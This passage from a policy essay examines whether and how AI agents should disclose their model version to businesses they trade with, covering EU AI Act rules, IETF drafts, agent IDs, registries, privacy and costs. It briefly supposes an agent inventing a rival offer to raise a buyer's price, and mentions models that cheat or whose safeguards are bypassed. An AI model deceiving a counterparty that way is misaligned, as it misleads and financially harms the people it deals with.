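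Saying which part of the agent changed also helps. Labels such as "new model" and "reworded prompt" reveal almost nothing about the operator's business, and they save the café chain from retesting after every correction to the prompt. The operator should send a message such as "same model since 5 October" even in weeks without a change. Otherwise, the café chain can't tell whether the agent is unchanged or the operator forgot to send a notice.

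## Who can require disclosure

Even a notice that small is voluntary unless someone can require it. The café chain can require the notice in its supply contract if its orders matter enough to the wholesaler. A small buyer needs help from someone with more power, such as a legislator or a company that controls access to payments or a busy website. As of December 2026, most of these bodies ask who sent an agent and what it may do, but few ask which model it runs.

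### What EU law gives a counterparty

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that make AI systems to design them so that people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

Under the guidelines that the European Commission (2026) published on 20 July, an agent that books, negotiates or buys should tell the people it deals with that it is an AI and on whose behalf it acts. The guidelines are not binding, but they are meant to shape how national authorities enforce the rules (Stephenson Harwood, *EU AI Act Update*). The agent need not name its model. An agent that introduced itself only as `claude-sonnet-4-6` might break the rule, because the Commission considers purely technical descriptions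 insufficient.

The guidelines also exclude messages between AI systems that are not intended to reach a person. If the café chain's agent and the wholesaler's agent settle Monday's order between themselves, Article 50 probably doesn't require either to disclose anything to the other. But if a café employee answers the wholesaler's agent directly, that agent has to tell them it is an AI.

Under a separate part of the Act, the maker of a general-purpose model must keep its documentation up to date and make it available to companies that build on the model, such as the software firm behind the wholesaler's agent. The European Commission's *Article 53* gives the text as amended to 27 July 2026. The minimum contents, listed in the European Commission's *Annex XII*, include the release date, architecture and licence, but not the model's name or version. Makers of open-source models are exempt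 unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

A voluntary code of practice fills the gap for companies that sign it. They fill in a *Model Documentation Form* with a unique model name and a list of the publicly available versions that the form covers, and they give both to companies that build on the model. They give evidence of authenticity, such as a hash or the web address of a hosted model, only to authorities that request it. The software firm loses little by this, because it can hash a downloadable file itself, and a web address doesn't show which weights the hosted model uses.

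On the form, the maker of a modified model also names the model it started from. That could cover a case like Cursor's Composer 2, but only for companies that build their own products on Composer 2, not for programmers who use Cursor.

The Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* reproduces the code, which requires signatories to update the documentation for new versions and keep old copies until ten years after the model reaches the market. They need only consider making any of it public. The software firm therefore receives the information, but none of these provisions entitles the café chain to learn the model version.

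Connic's *EU AI Act Article 50* (2026) reports that the summer's amending regulation postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change Article 50.

### What standards bodies are working on

A standards body can define a field for the model version, but it can't make anyone disclose which model they run. A buyer or a law could require the field. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) lists eight organisations working on different parts of AI standards.

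Agents came up in several sessions at IETF 127, held in San Francisco in November 2026. Flanagan reports that a joint session of the OAuth group and WIMSE, a group that works on identities for running software, discussed a confusion in OAuth between the identity of a program and the identity of one running copy. The distinction matters for version disclosure because two copies of the wholesaler's agent can run different models during a gradual rollout.

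Another session, AUDIT, concerned records of what agents do and who authorised them. It was an exploratory meeting on whether and how to set up a group. The IETF agenda allowed no presentations of draft solutions, so a standard is some way off. The OAuth proposals are further along, but Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, warns that a draft does not become a standard just because a group discusses it. McGuinness's optional model field is in one such individual draft.

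US government bodies are also focusing on identity. In *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the standards agency NIST, Fisher (2026) writes that agents need a strong identity foundation. In August 2026, Doug Cossa, the intelligence community's chief information officer, said that the government had no common system across its agencies for identifying agents. He described identity as the basis for deciding what an agent may do, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

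### "Know your agent" checks

Shops, banks and public services have more immediate power, because they can turn an agent away. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) advises public services and established businesses on how to use that power. Suppose somebody asks an agent to challenge a parking fine. The council's system would check the signature of the company that runs the agent, then check that the person's permission covers this fine and hasn't expired. It would also apply its own limits, such as asking the person to confirm anything irreversible. If all three checks pass, it would act on the request and send the person a receipt.

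None of the checks involves the model, so the council's limits hold whether the agent runs a reliable model or an attacker has hijacked it. They also work when the agent operates the user's own browser and the council can't tell that it is dealing with software.

The same approach protects the café chain less well than the council, because the council controls the action that could do harm and the chain doesn't. The chain loses money if the wholesaler fails to deliver. It can limit that loss by capping its order or using an escrow service, but it can't stop the seller's agent from making a promise the wholesaler won't keep.

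According to Loosemore, early payment schemes combine a signed instruction, a tightly restricted means of payment and a record. These establish what the user authorised. In its dispute with Perplexity, Amazon similarly demanded only that the agent identify itself.

| Who asks | Who sent the agent? | What may it do? | What is running? | Power to insist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Yes, under the guidelines, when it deals with people | No | Only that it is an AI | Law, with non-binding guidelines |
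| EU AI Act, Article 53, and the code of practice | No | No | Model name and versions, but only for companies that build on the model | Law, with a voluntary code |
| OAuth and WIMSE groups at the IETF | Under discussion | Under discussion | An optional field in one individual draft | None, unless others adopt the result |
| Public services that follow Loosemore | Yes | Yes | No | Can refuse the request |
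| Payment schemes that Loosemore describes | Yes | Yes | Not among the parts described | Can refuse the payment |
| Amazon, in the Perplexity dispute | Wants the agent to identify itself | Sets its own terms | No | Can block agents, within limits the courts are still settling |
| Registry proposed by Hadfield and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, the underlying models | None of its own |

### Pressure without a law

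In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues describe how services and governments could get agents to carry IDs. A service could limit how many requests an agent without an ID may make. It could also ask any visitor that fails a CAPTCHA to show an ID or accept restrictions. Governments could require banks to obtain IDs from agents that make large transactions, and large companies could avoid dealing with agents that have none. The basic ID in the paper has no field for the model version, so a service that wanted the version would have to ask for it.

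A large gatekeeper can press a firm to disclose when separate buyers may not. Suppose that disclosing the version costs the wholesaler's software firm €1,000 a year, and that the firm loses €50 a year in sales for each buyer who limits agents that don't disclose their version. The firm gains from disclosing once more than 20 buyers set such limits. That many separate cafés may never coordinate, but a marketplace that places orders for 100 buyers could cost the firm €5,000 a year by setting the same limit.

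Chan and colleagues compare this process with the spread of HTTPS, which encrypts web connections and uses certificates to verify sites' addresses. Browser makers, search engine companies and other organisations pushed for it together, without a central authority enforcing it, and browsers began to warn users about sites that lacked it. Software that reads agents' IDs could issue similar warnings.

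The comparison with website certificates works for identity but much less well for the model version. A browser checks that the certificate matches the site's address, that a recognised authority signed it and that it hasn't expired, and the result is the same yes or no for every visitor. A model version such as `claude-sonnet-4-6` can't be judged valid or invalid in this way. Buyers with different worries can reach opposite verdicts on the same version, as with Claude Opus 4.8, and Chan and colleagues concede that it is unclear what information would justify rejecting an agent.

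The certificates were also easier to issue. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit, was able to automate the work because a computer can test from outside whether an applicant controls a web address. No outside test identifies an agent's model as reliably.

Software could still check automatically whether a declaration is present, signed and current, and whether it names the same model as last week. These checks don't require judging which model is better. But if the café chain had 40 suppliers and each changed its model every 30 days, the chain would receive about nine warnings a week. People already ignore some warnings about untrustworthy websites, so its software should interrupt an employee only when the supplier or the order is important.

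### Registration and deployment cards

Hadfield and colleagues, in the online publication AI Frontiers, propose that agents register with a third party that ties each to a responsible person or company. The agent would then show a pseudonymous identifier. Like a licence plate, the identifier reveals little by itself, but someone the agent has harmed could ask the registry to trace the agent's owner.

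Counterparties could decide how much to check. For a single sack of beans, the café chain might only confirm that the seller's agent is registered. Before signing an annual contract, it might query the agent's profile, which should list its underlying models as a standard entry. The proposal needs no new law or government body, which makes it easier to start but leaves operators free to stay out. A model name in the registry is also only a declaration unless somebody checks it. Registration would have to be automatic because the proposal is meant to cover agents that exist for anywhere from 20 milliseconds to 20 years.

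The same article proposes "model deployment cards", regular reports in which AI companies would describe how their models behave in use. Most safety documents rely on tests done before release. A deployment card would add figures such as how often a model cheats, how often attempts to bypass its safeguards succeed, and how honest it is with users. Hadfield and colleagues suggest publishing one each quarter, with some parts open only to auditors or regulators. They expect that if one company started publishing them, others would feel pressure to follow.

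Deployment cards would make a version name more useful, since they could report how often each version honours its deals, which the café chain needs to know. However, honesty towards users is the wrong measure for a counterparty, because an agent can report truthfully to the wholesaler while inventing a rival offer to push up the café chain's price. The figures would also average over thousands of operators with different prompts.

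Quarterly reports may also come too late. If the seller changes its model every 30 days, it will have replaced at least two of the quarter's three versions before the report appears. A report would be more useful for a version that an operator has pinned for a year.

### Tracking people through their agents

Flanagan mainly worries that services could use agents' identifiers to link a person's activities. An agent's requests can reveal more than ordinary browsing. For example, a person might ask for a flight that suits a medical condition and arrives in time for a job interview their employer doesn't know about. Chan and colleagues compare the risk to cookies, the small files that let companies follow people across websites, and add that governments could force companies to reveal who is behind an ID.

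A model version alone is of little use for tracking a user, because many agents share it. A fuller declaration can reveal much more. If a personal assistant's system prompt contains the user's name and preferences, the prompt's hash is probably unique to that user, and two shops that compared hashes could tell that they had served the same person. The operator can prevent this by hashing the prompt with a different secret string for each shop.

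Hadfield and colleagues intend something similar with "pairwise" identifiers. In existing login systems, the word means that each service receives a different identifier for the same user. Their comparison with a licence plate is misleading on this point, since a plate looks the same to everyone. They also suggest leaving sensitive data with a neutral party, which would release it only through a legal process after an agent had caused harm.

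### People who run their own models, and small firms

A requirement to show an ID could shut out people who run agents on their own computers, with no company to issue one. Chan and colleagues suggest a free, automated service modelled on Let's Encrypt. It could give such an agent an identifier, but it couldn't verify which model the agent runs. If services required hardware evidence instead, a hobbyist might have to rent a secure machine at many times the price of an ordinary one.

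Small companies would have a similar problem with certificates. If testing a model version costs €5,000 and an operator changes versions every month, the yearly bill of €60,000 comes to €300 per customer for a firm with 200 customers and €3 for a firm with 20,000. Chan and colleagues also foresee that agents with IDs might come to deal mainly with one another, leaving users little choice but to accept the privacy risks. A service that refused old or cheap versions would mostly exclude people who can't afford newer ones.

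The best reply to these objections is to require disclosure only for actions that could do serious harm. Chan and colleagues propose starting with large financial transactions and services through which agents contact people, and would still let agents without IDs use services under tighter limits. Hadfield and colleagues list opening bank accounts, renting AI chips and synthesising biological materials. Similarly, people already need identification to open a bank account but not to buy something with cash.

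Limiting the requirement this way also fits what the information is worth. Knowing the version was worth 2.4 to the café chain on a deal that would earn it 10. If every amount were a thousand times larger, knowing it would be worth 2,400, which could pay for an auditor or a secure machine. Hardly any check is worth its cost for a single bag of coffee.

An agent can evade a threshold by splitting one payment of €10,000 into ten payments of €1,000. To catch this, a service has to link the payments, which requires the kind of lasting identifier that worries Flanagan. A bank can add up the payments from one account without learning what the agent does elsewhere. Catching an agent that spreads its payments over several banks would require the banks to share identifiers, and a government should have to justify that separately.
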